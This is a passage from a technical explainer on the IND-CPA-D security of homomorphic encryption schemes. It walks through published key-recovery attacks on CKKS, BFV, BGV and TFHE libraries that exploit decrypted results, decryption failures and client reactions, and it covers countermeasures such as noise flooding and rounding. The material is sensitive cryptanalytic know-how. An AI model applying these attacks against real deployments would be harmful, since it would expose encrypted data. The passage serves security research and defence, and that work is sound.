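Finally, the attacker guesses the secret bit. The scheme is IND-CPA-D secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible advantage. For exact schemes with negligible failure probability, IND-CPA-D security is equivalent to ordinary semantic security.

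The decryption oracle has to refuse when the two messages differ, because otherwise the attacker could submit 0 and 1 for encryption, ask for the decryption and learn the secret bit. When the messages are equal, the correct result is the same for both values of the bit, so an exact answer would not help the attacker.

CKKS is completely insecure in this game. The attacker submits 0 and 0, asks for the decryption of the resulting ciphertext, and computes the key. It then submits 0 and 1 and uses the key to decrypt the new ciphertext.

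An attacker can also win without finding the key, by using noise that depends on the message. *Attacks Against the CPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (Stehlé, 2024) gives the example of a function that adds the squares of half its inputs and subtracts the squares of the other half. The correct result is 0 whether all the inputs are 0 or all are 1, so the decryption oracle will answer.

If two inputs are encrypted with a scaling factor of 1,000 and noises of 3 and 5, the raw decryptions of two zeros are 3 and 5, and the difference of their squares is 9 − 25 = −16. The raw decryptions of two ones are 1,003 and 1,005, and the difference of their squares is −4,016. After the server divides by 1,000 to restore the scale, the results are about 0 and −4, which decode to 0 and −0.004. Someone who sees −0.004 where the answer should be 0 has good reason to think the inputs were ones. No efficient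 test could have revealed this from the ciphertext. For this reason, Li and Micciancio advise designers of improved schemes to aim for IND-CPA-D security, not just prevent key recovery.

The number of decryptions can matter too. An application might limit them by choosing a new key after every k results. Li and Micciancio prove that, for every fixed k of at least 2, some approximate scheme is secure against attackers who see k decryptions but not against those who see k + 1. Their construction is artificial. Its decryption algorithm hides a share of the secret key in the small error of each result, and an attacker needs k + 1 shares to reconstruct the key. For ordinary CKKS, limiting decryptions offers little protection, since one result can reveal the whole key.

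### Passive and active attacks

The attacker in the IND-CPA-D game can choose messages and functions, but can only ask to decrypt ciphertexts that the oracles produced. This makes the attack on CKKS passive, unlike attacks in which the attacker invents ciphertexts and sees them decrypted.

An active attack on CKKS requires almost no calculation. *CCA attack resistance of the CKKS scheme*, a discussion on the OpenFHE forum, describes a malformed ciphertext that decrypts to the secret key. The equivalent in the toy scheme is ((96, 0), 0). Since 96 is −1 modulo 97, its raw decryption is 0 + 5 = 5, the first entry of the key. Users of homomorphic encryption are expected to prevent such attacks by other means, and HElib's advice is never to decrypt an invalid ciphertext. This advice does not stop the passive attack, because every ciphertext in it is valid.

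### Who sees decrypted results?

Critics of the new definition doubted that the attack would matter much in practice. In *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice*, Cheon, Hong and Kim (2020) responded within months by examining which applications the attack affects. Stehlé, in a slide that cites their reply, states the objection as a question: why would a client make the output of a confidential computation public?

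The objection is correct for a client that encrypts its own data, decrypts the result and keeps it. The server then has no decryption to subtract, and ordinary semantic security is enough. HEAAN's security notice says that CKKS is secure as long as nobody else learns the decrypted values, and the library provides a separate decryption function for results the user intends to share.

Some applications, however, exist to share results. Li and Micciancio describe hospitals that encrypt patient records under a common public key and upload them to a cloud service. An investigator requests a statistic, the service computes it on the ciphertexts, and the holder of the secret key decrypts the answer. Even if the service has checked that the statistic reveals nothing about individual patients, an investigator who also has the ciphertext of the answer may be able to use the noise in the answer to recover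 the secret key, which decrypts every hospital's records.

OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes a similar case, in which several companies or institutions pool encrypted data to train a model that each of them then receives. Any of them might use the model to recover the key and decrypt the others' data. The same can happen in threshold encryption, where several parties hold shares of the secret key and must cooperate to decrypt. All of them see the result, although none is supposed to know the whole key. OpenFHE's *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption* lists this as a setting where the attack applies, and Checri, Sirdey and colleagues find that existing threshold versions of CKKS, BFV and BGV are particularly exposed.

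In these cases the attacker may be one of the people who supplied the data. In *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, Cheon, Choe and colleagues describe an attacker who encrypts messages correctly, requests computations on them and sees the results. They consider IND-CPA-D a model of specific applications, and say that ordinary semantic security suffices when the only people with access to the data are the person who encrypts it and the key holder.

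How much the attacker sees also matters. In the experiments, the attacker had all 2¹⁵ slots in full floating-point precision, and the results do not show that anyone could find a key from a single rounded percentage. A patient who tells the hospital that a model predicted a 12 percent risk reveals far less than one who sends back the program's complete output. But software commonly passes complete arrays between programs, and a developer who saves them in a shared log may not realise that the last digits are sensitive.

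### One bit per ciphertext

A client can also give information away without showing anyone a result. Stehlé points out that this can happen when the client asks the server to repeat a computation because the result looked strange. An honest server would learn little from the request, but a dishonest one can prepare ciphertexts so that the client's reaction depends on the key.

*Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) describes an efficient attack of this kind. The client decrypts each ciphertext that the server returns and checks whether every slot is within an expected range, such as −1 to 1. If so, it accepts the result; otherwise, it retries or reports an error. The server sees only whether the client accepted the result, not the decrypted values.

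The server needs the public key and the rotation keys, which are evaluation keys for moving data between slots. With these it can perform coefficient-to-slot, a standard operation that puts the coefficients of an encrypted polynomial into separate slots. Clients often publish the necessary keys because CKKS bootstrapping uses the same operation.

The attack assumes that each coefficient of the secret key is −1, 0 or 1, which is common in CKKS, and proceeds as follows:

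1. The server takes the public key, which is an encryption of zero, and subtracts the scaling factor from its mask. This turns it into an encryption of the secret key, much as subtracting 1 from a mask entry did in the toy scheme.
2. It applies coefficient-to-slot, so that each slot contains one coefficient of the key.
3. It multiplies one slot by 4 and all the others by 0, adds a fresh encryption of zero, and sends the ciphertext to the client. If the client rejects it, the coefficient is not 0.
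4. For each coefficient that is not 0, it prepares a similar ciphertext, subtracts 4 from the slot and sends that too. The client's reaction reveals the sign.

The client's reactions identify each coefficient:

| Key coefficient | Slot in step 3 | Reaction | Slot in step 4 | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | accepts | none sent | none |
| 1 | 4 | rejects | 0 | accepts |
| −1 | −4 | rejects | −8 | rejects |

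All the slots also contain noise, but it is much too small to affect the outcome.

The attack needs one query for each of the N coefficients and another for each that is not 0, so at most 2N queries in total. If the three possible values of a coefficient are equally likely, the average is 5N/3. In tests with the Lattigo library, Bian and colleagues needed about 6,800 queries for N = 2¹² and about 109,000 for N = 2¹⁶. They recovered the complete key in every run, in about 30 seconds for the smaller ring and 142 minutes for one setting of the larger ring.

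An attacker who relies only on the client's reactions could not do much better. There are 3^N possible keys and each reaction gives one bit, so some keys require at least N·log₂ 3 queries, or about 104,000 for N = 2¹⁶.

Many CKKS systems use sparse keys, in which nearly all coefficients are 0, to speed up bootstrapping. Recovering these keys takes far fewer queries, because the server can test many coefficients at once. If the client accepts the ciphertext, all the tested coefficients are 0. If not, the server splits the group in half and tests each half. With N = 2¹⁶ and 128 nonzero coefficients, this took 1,801 queries. The server can then work out the signs from the public key by lattice reduction, without further queries, which took 25 minutes for 128 nonzero coefficients.

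The server has to send ciphertexts that no honest computation would produce, so this is an active attack and falls outside the IND-CPA-D game. Bian and colleagues call the two settings incomparable because their attacker can submit any ciphertext but learns only one bit each time. Their attack does not break RLWE or the semantic security of CKKS.

A client cannot easily recognise the altered ciphertexts. The fresh encryption of zero makes them look unrelated to each other and, if RLWE is hard, indistinguishable from ordinary ciphertexts. The server can also add its test to the ciphertext of a genuine result. If the tested coefficient is 0, the client receives the answer it expected and has no reason to be suspicious.

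Adding noise to the decrypted result doesn't help much either. To bring a slot with a value of 4 back into the permitted range, the noise would have to be at least 3, which would also make the client reject honest results. Bian and colleagues recommend that the client behave the same outwardly whether or not a result passes the check. If that is impossible, the client should limit and monitor the number of rejections for each key. The basic attack would be easy to notice, since the client rejects three out of five ciphertexts on average, or about 65,000 in total for N = 2¹⁶. The version for sparse keys needs few enough queries that a busy service might overlook it.

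The tests used a simulated client that reported whether each ciphertext passed the check. They show that the attack works when a server can see this result, but not how many deployed systems reveal it. A system is safe from this attack if its client decrypts only ciphertexts that it knows came from the agreed computation, or if the server cannot see the result.

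## Do schemes that decrypt exactly avoid the problem?

Exact schemes avoid the problem only if their decryptions are almost never wrong, whatever computation an attacker requests. A correct result contains no noise, so an observer who knows the inputs and the function learns nothing new from it. When a result is wrong, the observer learns that the noise, which depends on the key and the messages, exceeded the rounding threshold. In 2024, two research groups published attacks that use such failures to recover secret keys from BFV, BGV and TFHE.

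### If every decryption is right

In the paper where they broke CKKS, Li and Micciancio also proved that an exact scheme is IND-CPA-D secure if and only if it is semantically secure. IND-CPA-D security implies semantic security because an attacker in the IND-CPA-D game can ignore the decryption oracle. The converse holds because the attacker can work out the oracle's answers alone.

Suppose that an attacker A wins the IND-CPA-D game against an exact scheme. A second attacker, B, who sees no decryptions, can use A to break semantic security by answering A's requests as follows:

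- When A submits two messages for encryption, B records both and returns a ciphertext.
- When A requests an evaluation, B runs the public evaluation algorithm. B also applies the function to the recorded messages and records the two results.
- When A requests a decryption, B looks up the two messages on record for that ciphertext. If they are equal, B returns that message, and otherwise B refuses.

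B never needs the secret key. If real decryption is always correct, B's answers match those of the real oracle, so A does as well as in the real game. For many encryption requests, the proof uses the same hybrid argument as for many inputs, placing the ciphertext that B is trying to break in the position that changes.

For example, an observer who knows that two ciphertexts contain 17 and 25, and that the server added them, learns nothing new from seeing the decrypted result, 42.

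Li and Micciancio point out that the proof depends on correct decryption. Their definition of correctness allows wrong results, but only with negligible probability over the random choices made in encryption and evaluation.

### How often exact schemes fail

Most implementations allow a much higher failure probability than that. Stehlé puts the usual failure probabilities between 2⁻¹⁵ and 2⁻⁵⁰. According to Cheon and colleagues, the default settings of TFHE-rs, a widely used TFHE library, allow a failure probability of up to 2⁻⁴⁰ per bootstrapping, or about one in a trillion. For Concrete-python, a compiler that builds on TFHE-rs, the figure was about 2⁻¹⁷, or one in 131,000.

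Tolerating decryption failures makes the schemes faster, and a client who keeps the results private may never notice a failure. But an attacker can run far more computations than an ordinary client and collect the failures. Most published failure probabilities also rely on average-case estimates, which can be badly wrong if an attacker chooses related inputs.

A decryption failure can reveal a message because the noise depends on the message. In the integer scheme, suppose again that r₁ = 3 and r₂ = 5. The first ciphertext encrypts 0 and the second encrypts an unknown bit, so their product should decrypt to 0 either way. Before reduction modulo the key p, the noisy value of the product is 60 if the unknown bit is 0 and 66 if it is 1.

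If p is 125, decryption uses the remainder between −62.5 and 62.5. The value 60 lies in this range and is even, so it decrypts correctly to 0. The value 66 becomes −59, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1. This error reveals the unknown bit, even though the correct result is 0 for either value of the bit.

With random r₁ and r₂, a failure would make a 1 more likely but not certain. In the general form of this attack, described by Stehlé, the attacker finds a function and two lists of inputs that give the same correct result but different probabilities of decryption failure. If decryption fails, the list with the higher failure probability is the better guess.

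### Combining an unknown bit with a false one

Cheon and colleagues give a simpler attack that works against almost any exact scheme that sometimes fails. It uses the logical operation AND, which gives true only if both of its inputs are true:

1. The attacker submits the messages true and false for encryption, and receives a ciphertext of one of them. This is the unknown bit.
2. The attacker submits false and false, and receives a ciphertext that certainly contains false.
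3. The attacker requests the AND of the two ciphertexts. The correct result is false for both values of the unknown bit, so the decryption oracle will answer.
4. The attacker guesses that the unknown bit is true if the decrypted result is true, and false otherwise.

Let p be the probability that the ciphertext from step 2 fails and behaves like an encryption of true. When it does, the AND returns the unknown bit itself. Leaving aside other failures, the attacker is always right if the unknown bit is false, and right with probability p if it is true. Both values are equally likely, so the guess is right with probability

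½·1 + ½·p = ½ + p/2.

Without failures, the attacker would be right exactly half the time.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 with N separate encryptions of false raises the attacker's probability of guessing correctly to about ½ + Np/2 when Np is small. If p is 2⁻⁴⁰ and N is 2⁴⁰, the attacker guesses correctly about 82 percent of the time.

The attacker can do this with one decrypted bit instead of N, because the server can combine all the AND results with OR, which gives true if at least one of its inputs is true. Fresh encryptions of false rarely fail, so the attacker can replace them with the results of long computations that should give false but have accumulated more noise.

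### How much failures can add

The proof of the lemma also bounds how much an attacker can learn from decryption failures. B's answers differ from the real oracle's only when a decryption is wrong. If each of D decryptions fails with probability at most p, the chance that any of them fails is at most D·p. Cheon and colleagues conclude that access to decryptions adds no more than about D·p to the attacker's advantage. Their AND attack comes close to this bound, so the bound cannot be much improved in general.

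With p = 2⁻⁴⁰, a million decryptions add at most about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. A billion add at most about one in a thousand, and at 2⁴⁰ decryptions the bound guarantees nothing. With p = 2⁻¹²⁸, even 2⁴⁰ decryptions add at most about 2⁻⁸⁸.

These numbers hold only if p covers every computation the attacker may request, including very large ones. If the attacker uses OR to combine 2³⁰ AND results that each fail with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, the single output is wrong with probability up to about 2⁻¹⁰. A service that limits the number of decryptions but not the size of the computations therefore gains little protection.

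*Relations Among New CCA Security Notions for Approximate FHE*, by Brzuska, Canard and colleagues, shows that IND-CPA-D and its weaker variants are all equivalent to semantic security for schemes that decrypt correctly. Without correctness, the variants are not all equivalent. For example, a scheme can resist every attacker who submits only one pair of different messages, but not an attacker who submits several. The paper classes every scheme that lacks correctness as approximate, even if its designers call it exact.

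### Moving the noise into the message

An attacker against BFV can cause a decryption failure instead of waiting for a rare one. Cheon and colleagues recovered keys from OpenFHE's version of the scheme by repeatedly adding an encryption of 0 to itself.

Suppose that a small BFV-like scheme multiplies each message by 16 before adding the noise, and that an encryption of 0 has a noise of 3. An attacker doubles the ciphertext four times, each time by adding the result to itself, which raises the noise to 48. The correct result is still 0, but decryption divides 48 by 16 and returns 3, the noise of the original ciphertext. The attacker can then subtract this noise from the original ciphertext's body to get an exact equation in the key, as in the attack on CKKS.

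In the experiment on OpenFHE, the polynomials had 4,096 coefficients, the modulus was about 2⁶⁰, and the scheme multiplied messages by almost exactly 2⁴⁴. After 44 doublings, the noise had moved into the position of the message, so a single decryption returned all 4,096 coefficients of the original noise. Linear algebra then gave the key. The attack uses only additions, and Stehlé calls it instantaneous.

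This computation would have seemed safe under an average-case estimate, which would have put the probability of a failure below 2 to the power of minus 100 million. That estimate assumes independent inputs, for which 44 successive additions would multiply the typical noise by only 2²², or about 4 million. The actual factor is 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion.

Stehlé later traced OpenFHE's weakness to a different mistake. The library used the safe rule that the noise of a sum is at most the sum of the noises, but it multiplied the noise bound by k for k additions. For 44 additions, it therefore allowed for a factor of 44 instead of 2⁴⁴. A correct worst-case bound would have shown that the chosen modulus was too small for the computation.

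### Finding the noise from right and wrong answers

Checri, Sirdey and colleagues independently developed a similar attack in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes*. In its basic version, the attacker only needs to know whether each decryption is correct.

We can carry it out in the toy scheme modulo 97, where a raw decryption rounds to 0 if it is within 24.25 of 0, a quarter of the modulus. The ciphertext ((3, 7), 95) encrypts 0 with a noise of 3, which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker requests multiples of it and sees the decrypted bits:

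| Multiple | Noise (hidden from the attacker) | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 24 | 0 |
| 16 | 48 | 1 |
| 12 | 36 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 1 |

The correct answer is always 0, so the IND-CPA-D game allows every request. Doubling the multiple shows that the first failure lies between 8 and 16, and repeatedly halving this interval shows that it is at 9. The size of the noise is therefore between 24.25/9 = 2.69 and 24.25/8 = 3.03, and since it is a whole number, it must be 3.

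The noise could still be 3 or −3. The attacker takes another encryption of 0, ((7, 40), 86), and finds in the same way that its noise has size 1 and its last correct multiple is 24. The attacker then adds 8 times the first ciphertext to 24 times the second. If the noises had the same sign, the sum would have a noise of 48 or −48 and decrypt to 1. It decrypts to 0, so the noises are either 3 and −1 or −3 and 1.

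With 3 and −1, the equations are 3s₁ + 7s₂ = 92 and 7s₁ + 40s₂ = 87, whose solution is the real key, (5, 11). The other choice gives (40, 80). The attacker can identify the right key by trying both on a few more encryptions of known messages.

This method identifies the noise for certain only if its size is below half the square root of the modulus, or about 4.9 in the toy scheme. Larger noises can be impossible to tell apart, as with 13 and 14, which both cause the first failure at the multiple 2. BFV and BGV use moduli so large that fresh ciphertexts almost always meet the size condition. With TFHE's smaller modulus, only some ciphertexts meet it, and the attacker discards the others.

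Checri and colleagues ran the attack on several libraries with an ordinary laptop:

| Library and scheme | Entries or coefficients in the key | Encryptions | Decryptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFHElib, TFHE | 700 | 3,678 | 146,072 | 0.2 seconds |
| SEAL, BGV | 4,096 | 8,183 | 661,647 | 52 seconds |
| SEAL, BFV | 4,096 | 7,393 | 664,138 | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| Lattigo, BFV | 4,096 | 7,983 | 326,947 | 1 minute 25 seconds |
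| OpenFHE, BGV | 16,384 | 32,779 | 3,475,514 | 69 minutes |
| OpenFHE, BFV | 16,384 | 32,700 | 6,630,736 | 76 minutes |

For BFV and BGV, the attack needed about twice as many encryptions as the key has coefficients, because it kept only ciphertexts whose noises had the same sign. For SEAL's BFV, it used about 90 decryptions per ciphertext. A person who occasionally complains about a strange result would not provide that many answers, but an automated service that decrypts on request might.

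Some ciphertexts make the attack even easier. If an encryption of 0 still decrypts to 0 however often the attacker doubles it, its noise is exactly 0 and it gives an equation in the key straight away. In a test with a modulus of 2²⁴⁰ and typical fresh noise, about 13 percent of the ciphertexts were of this kind. *HE-OFT* (2026), which uses CKKS in its system for fine-tuning models with encrypted data, explains that an attacker can recognise zero noise only if decryption includes a rounding step that visibly succeeds or fails, and that CKKS has no such step.

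HElib was the only library that resisted the attack. It tracks an upper bound on the noise of every ciphertext and does not decrypt when the bound gets too large, so the attacker never saw the first wrong answer. Checri and colleagues caution that a modified attack might still narrow down the possible noises and so weaken the encryption.

### Learning a TFHE key from rare failures

The attack on TFHElib used plain additions without bootstrapping. TFHE-rs bootstraps at every gate, so Cheon and colleagues used failures of the bootstrapping itself.

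Early in each bootstrapping, the server switches the ciphertext to a much smaller modulus, 1,024 with the default settings studied. Anyone can calculate the resulting rounding errors, which lie between −½ and ½. Because TFHE keys are binary, these errors contribute to the noise only where the key has a 1. Bootstrapping fails if these contributions and the noise already present add up to more than 64. *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, from Zama, the company that develops TFHE-rs, also identifies modulus switching as a major source of error.

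After a failure, the attacker knows that the rounding errors where the key has a 1 were probably larger than usual. The errors where the key has a 0 did not affect the outcome, so they are as likely to be negative as positive. One failure reveals little about any single position, but the attacker can average the errors over many failures. The averages stay near 0 where the key has a 0 and are clearly positive where it has a 1.

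To produce failures, the attacker encrypts true, requests the AND of this ciphertext with itself, and then requests the AND of the result with itself. The final result should decrypt to true, so false indicates a failure. Using the same ciphertext for both inputs doubles the noise, which makes a failure more likely.

Cheon and colleagues could not afford to collect real failures at the default settings. A gate took about 10 milliseconds, so the roughly 2⁴⁰ gates needed for one failure would have kept a single processor thread busy for more than 300 years. They estimated that even a specialised hardware accelerator would need about a year. They therefore tested the attack in two other ways:

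- They changed the settings so that about 1 percent of bootstrappings failed, while semantic security remained at an estimated 128 bits. After a million attempts through the library's ordinary interface, they had 597 of the 600 key entries right. An attacker could find the other three by trying similar keys, since there are only about 36 million ways to choose three positions out of 600.
- They kept the default settings and simulated the rounding errors that accompany a failure. Fewer than 256 simulated failures gave the complete key.

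Stehlé estimates that finding 256 real failures would take about 2¹⁶, or 65,000, processor-years. The attacker could divide this work among many machines, but would also have to see about 2⁴⁸ decrypted bits. Cheon and colleagues calculated a lower failure probability, about 2^(−44.4), for a gate with two identical inputs. At that rate, the attack would need about twenty times as much processor time and twenty times as many decrypted bits. The attack was therefore not an immediate danger to users of those settings, but it would become easier with faster bootstrapping or settings that fail more often.

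Attackers who can alter ciphertexts need far fewer answers. *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes an attack in which a dishonest server adds chosen errors to a client's ciphertexts and observes which ones no longer decrypt correctly. Using timing measurements as well, the attack recovered a 630-bit TFHE key after 19,838 queries. This active attack falls outside the IND-CPA-D game.

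CKKS bootstrapping can fail in a similar way. It approximates reduction modulo q with a polynomial that is accurate only within a certain range, and its output is meaningless when the input falls outside that range. Stehlé notes that such a failure gives the attacker the same kind of information about the key as a failure in TFHE. For OpenFHE, he gives failure probabilities from 2⁻⁵⁷ to 2⁻²² (about one in 4 million).

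Stehlé suggests that "the situation is arguably worse for exact schemes" than for CKKS. Li and Micciancio's attack requires the decrypted numbers, but in the attack on TFHE-rs, the attacker only has to know which results were wrong, and a client's reactions can reveal this.

### New kinds of bootstrapping and switching between schemes

Reducing the failure probability stops the 2024 attacks, but weaknesses remain in some newer constructions, including relaxed functional bootstrapping for BFV and BGV. Ordinary bootstrapping for these schemes is slow and only refreshes the ciphertext. In *Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, Liu and Wang propose a simpler procedure that also applies a function to the message without extra computation.

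This procedure can be orders of magnitude faster, but Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025), in *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, found a key-recovery attack that works against every existing version of it. The attack takes less than 10 minutes, and less than 1 minute for some versions. It works even when the bootstrapping has a negligible failure probability.

This doesn't contradict Li and Micciancio's lemma. The lemma would rule out the attack if every result the attacker could request were correct except with negligible probability, so the stated failure probability cannot cover all the results the attacker can obtain. Liu and colleagues propose a new form of modulus switching that blocks both their attack and the earlier ones based on rounding errors, with almost no slowdown. They also argue that IND-CPA-D is too weak for some applications, even against passive attackers.

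Combining an exact scheme with an approximate one creates another weakness. CKKS is fast at arithmetic on long lists of numbers but poor at comparisons. TFHE and its close relative FHEW handle comparisons well, so some programs convert a CKKS ciphertext into one for an exact scheme partway through a computation.

The CKKS noise can then become part of the exact scheme's message. Suppose a CKKS encryption of 0 has noise 3, and a program converts it to the exact scheme and tests whether the result is greater than 0. If the conversion keeps the last digits, the test runs on 3 and returns true. With noise −3, it would return false. The decrypted bit therefore reveals the sign of the CKKS noise, even though the exact scheme evaluated the test correctly.

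In *How (not) to Switch FHE Schemes*, Santato and Zanotto (2026) show that PEGASUS, a well-known construction for switching from CKKS to an exact scheme, is not IND-CPA-D secure. They also implemented a key-recovery attack on the conversion from CKKS to FHEW in OpenFHE. Switching is not inherently unsafe, since they give conditions under which a combined scheme is IND-CPA-D secure. But exact decryption at the end does not protect the scheme if the conversion has already made the noise part of the message.

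## What makes it safe to release decrypted results?

A client can safely release a decrypted result if anyone who knows the correct answer could have produced the same output without the key. Approximate schemes can come close to this by covering their noise with fresh random noise or by rounding it away. Exact schemes can do so by making decryption errors very rare. Each guarantee holds only for the computations the designer allowed for, and several attacks have succeeded by requesting other computations.

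### Noise flooding

In noise flooding, the key holder decrypts a ciphertext to m + e, where m is the encoded message and e the noise, and adds a random number r before releasing the result. An observer who subtracts the result from the ciphertext's body b gets a·s − r instead of a·s. This is a noisy equation in the key s, as in LWE, with r as the error.

The noise added before release has to be much larger than the noise already in the ciphertext. Suppose CKKS encodes 2.5 as 2,500,000,000 and the ciphertext contains noise of 3. If the client adds noise of 4,214, it releases 2,500,004,217, which decodes to 2.500004217. An observer who knows that the answer is 2.5 can calculate the total error, 4,217. But if the added noise is typically in the thousands, an original noise of 0 or −3 would have been almost as likely to give this total. The added noise also makes the last few digits useless to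 honest recipients.

Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022) proved how much noise is enough to make decrypted results safe to release in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy adds enough noise to published statistics that no single person's data noticeably affect them. Here the noise hides the small shift e.

Let t be a public upper bound on the size of e, calculated from the computation and the range of its inputs. The key holder draws r from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation γt, so the released value, m + e + r, is Gaussian around m + e. Anyone who knows m can simulate this value by drawing from a Gaussian of the same width around m. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is e²/(2γ²t²) for these two Gaussians, which is at most 1/(2γ²). Their statistical distance is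 at most the square root of half the divergence, or 1/(2γ). With γ = 1,000, even an observer with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most 1/2,000 in telling the real value from the simulated one.

Once simulated values replace the real ones, the attacker could have computed everything it sees on its own. The argument for exact schemes then applies, and semantic security is enough for IND-CPA-D security.

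A CKKS result has n coefficients, and an attacker may see q results. Adding the statistical distances for each result would give q√n/(2γ). Li and colleagues instead add the divergences and convert the total to a statistical distance only once, which gives √(qn)/(2γ). A hundred times as many results therefore require only ten times as much noise. In *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*, Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) checked this argument with the proof assistant Rocq, including the case where the attacker chooses each request after seeing the earlier answers. Their theorem assumes that the bound t never fails, and they have not yet verified that CKKS meets the theorem's assumptions.

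### The cost in precision

Each doubling of γ costs one more bit of the result. For s bits of statistical security, Li and colleagues set γ to √(24qn)·2^(s/2). With n = 2¹⁵, CKKS then loses the following number of bits, in addition to those its own noise has already spoiled:

| Statistical security s | 1 result | 1,024 results | 32,768 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25.79 | 30.79 | 33.29 |
| 64 | 41.79 | 46.79 | 49.29 |
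| 80 | 49.79 | 54.79 | 57.29 |
| 128 | 73.79 | 78.79 | 81.29 |

The exponent is s/2 because Li and colleagues measure security by the square of the usual advantage. Therefore, 64 bits of statistical security allow an ordinary advantage of up to 2⁻³², not 2⁻⁶⁴. With the noise in the table, the formula that Lee and colleagues verified limits the increase in the attacker's chance of winning to about 2⁻³⁵, or one in 40 billion. Faster computers don't help the attacker exceed this limit, so Li and colleagues consider it reasonable to choose s below the usual 128 bits. However, each time a client changes its key to release more results, the attacker gets another chance.

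A loss of 47 bits is about 14 decimal digits. If an application needs 32 bits of precision and its library handles 64, only 32 remain for the CKKS noise and the flooding together, so s can be at most about 32. Li and colleagues think this is too low for most applications. Some machine-learning programs need only 8 or 16 bits, which leaves room for s between 64 and 80. Libraries with 128-bit arithmetic can accommodate either kind of application.

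To show that much smaller noise would be unsafe, Li and colleagues describe an attack that uses 60 ciphertexts. The ciphertexts encrypt either 60 zeros, or 45 copies of a number B and 15 of −B, each encrypted separately. The server multiplies the ciphertexts in pairs, chosen so that the 30 products should add up to 0 in both cases, and then adds the products. The noise is larger when the inputs are not zero, so the attacker uses the size of the error in the released result to guess which inputs were encrypted.

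From this attack they derive that κ-bit security requires about κ/4 bits of extra noise, minus a term that grows with log n, while κ/2 bits plus a similar term are sufficient. The bounds nearly match as κ grows but are far apart at practical sizes. For κ = 128 and n = 2¹⁵, the lower bound is about 9.5 bits if we ignore constant factors, compared with about 74 bits in the table. A better analysis might therefore save a lot of precision.

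### Adding less noise

An average-case estimate gives a smaller t than a worst-case bound, so less flooding is added. *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* shows that an attacker can defeat this reduced flooding by adding k copies of one encryption of 0. If e is the noise in that encryption, the sum has noise k·e, but an estimate that assumes independent inputs grows only with √k, and so does the flooding. Dividing the released result by k leaves e plus an error proportional to 1/√k. With a large enough k, the attacker can round this to get e exactly, then recover the key by linear algebra.

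They tested the attack on OpenFHE with polynomials of 2¹⁴ coefficients and 30 bits of statistical security. With k = 2⁵⁷, which takes only 57 doublings, the attack succeeded with one released result in all 100 trials. The encryption, evaluation and decryption took 2.7 seconds, and the algebra took about a minute. Each extra bit of statistical security only forces the attacker to double once more, as long as the modulus is large enough.

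Estimates from trial runs have the same weakness if the attacker can choose a larger k than the one in the trial. Guo and colleagues also found that deriving the flooding noise from the ciphertext with a pseudorandom generator, as HElib does, adds no protection.

In *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures*, Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues study attackers who cannot choose such inputs. In their model, every computation is carried out honestly and starts from fresh, independent ciphertexts that no other computation uses. Average-case estimates are then accurate, and security depends on how much each result helps the best known attacks. Each result gives a noisy linear equation about the key. An attacker can combine these equations with the public key in a lattice attack, guess the coefficients that have become nearly certain, or do both.

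Bergamaschi and colleagues compare several levels of flooding. The lowest has the same variance as the noise already present and loses about one bit of precision. Another multiplies that variance by the number of results the attacker sees. Calculating the effect directly took about a week on a supercomputer, even for polynomials with only 256 coefficients and 16 results, so they derived formulas for realistic sizes. A designer can use these formulas to decide how often to change the key. The formulas give estimates for known attacks, not proofs of security, and the researchers do not recommend a particular level of flooding.

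Ogilvie (2025), in *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem*, proves security with less noise by looking more closely at what the CKKS noise reveals. After rescaling, much of it comes from rounding. When the toy ciphertext ((20, 31), 6) changed from modulus 97 to 49, for example, the rounding errors were about −0.10 and 0.34 in the mask and −0.03 in the body. For a key (s₁, s₂), they contribute

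0.10·s₁ − 0.34·s₂ − 0.03

to the noise. The server knows these coefficients, so a released result gives it a linear hint about the key.

The HintLWE problem is LWE with such hints, each covered by fresh noise. If the key and the fresh noise are both Gaussian, the key's distribution given the hints is still Gaussian, but with a smaller spread. Enough uncertainty can remain for ordinary LWE to be hard, and Ogilvie's proof uses a reduction of this kind. When rounding noise dominates, as it often does in practice, giving up as little as two bits of precision can restore a high level of security against passive key recovery. The amount of noise also no longer depends on the number of results.

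The two-bit figure applies only to key recovery. An attacker might still learn something about the messages without finding the key, as in the attack with 60 ciphertexts. Ogilvie also proves full IND-CPA-D security with substantially less noise than earlier proofs needed.

The client can also round the noise away instead of covering it. In *Practical q-IND-CPA-D-Secure Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Bossuat, Costache and colleagues discard the lowest r bits of each CKKS result, where r comes from a bound on the noise. If the bound holds with probability δ, seeing q results adds at most 1 − δ^q to the attacker's advantage. Their practical parameters keep the advantage below 2⁻¹²⁸ while losing only a few bits of precision. Their estimator also accounts for related inputs, so it would not misestimate the noise when copies of one ciphertext are added.

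Rounding is safe only if the noise cannot change the rounded result. Suppose the client rounds to the nearest thousand and the correct value is 2,500. Noise of 3 gives 3,000 and noise of −3 gives 2,000, so the result reveals the sign of the noise. Bossuat and colleagues impose a condition on the results that excludes such cases. This condition may be hard to guarantee in an application whose results can be any real number.

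### Measuring the noise in each ciphertext

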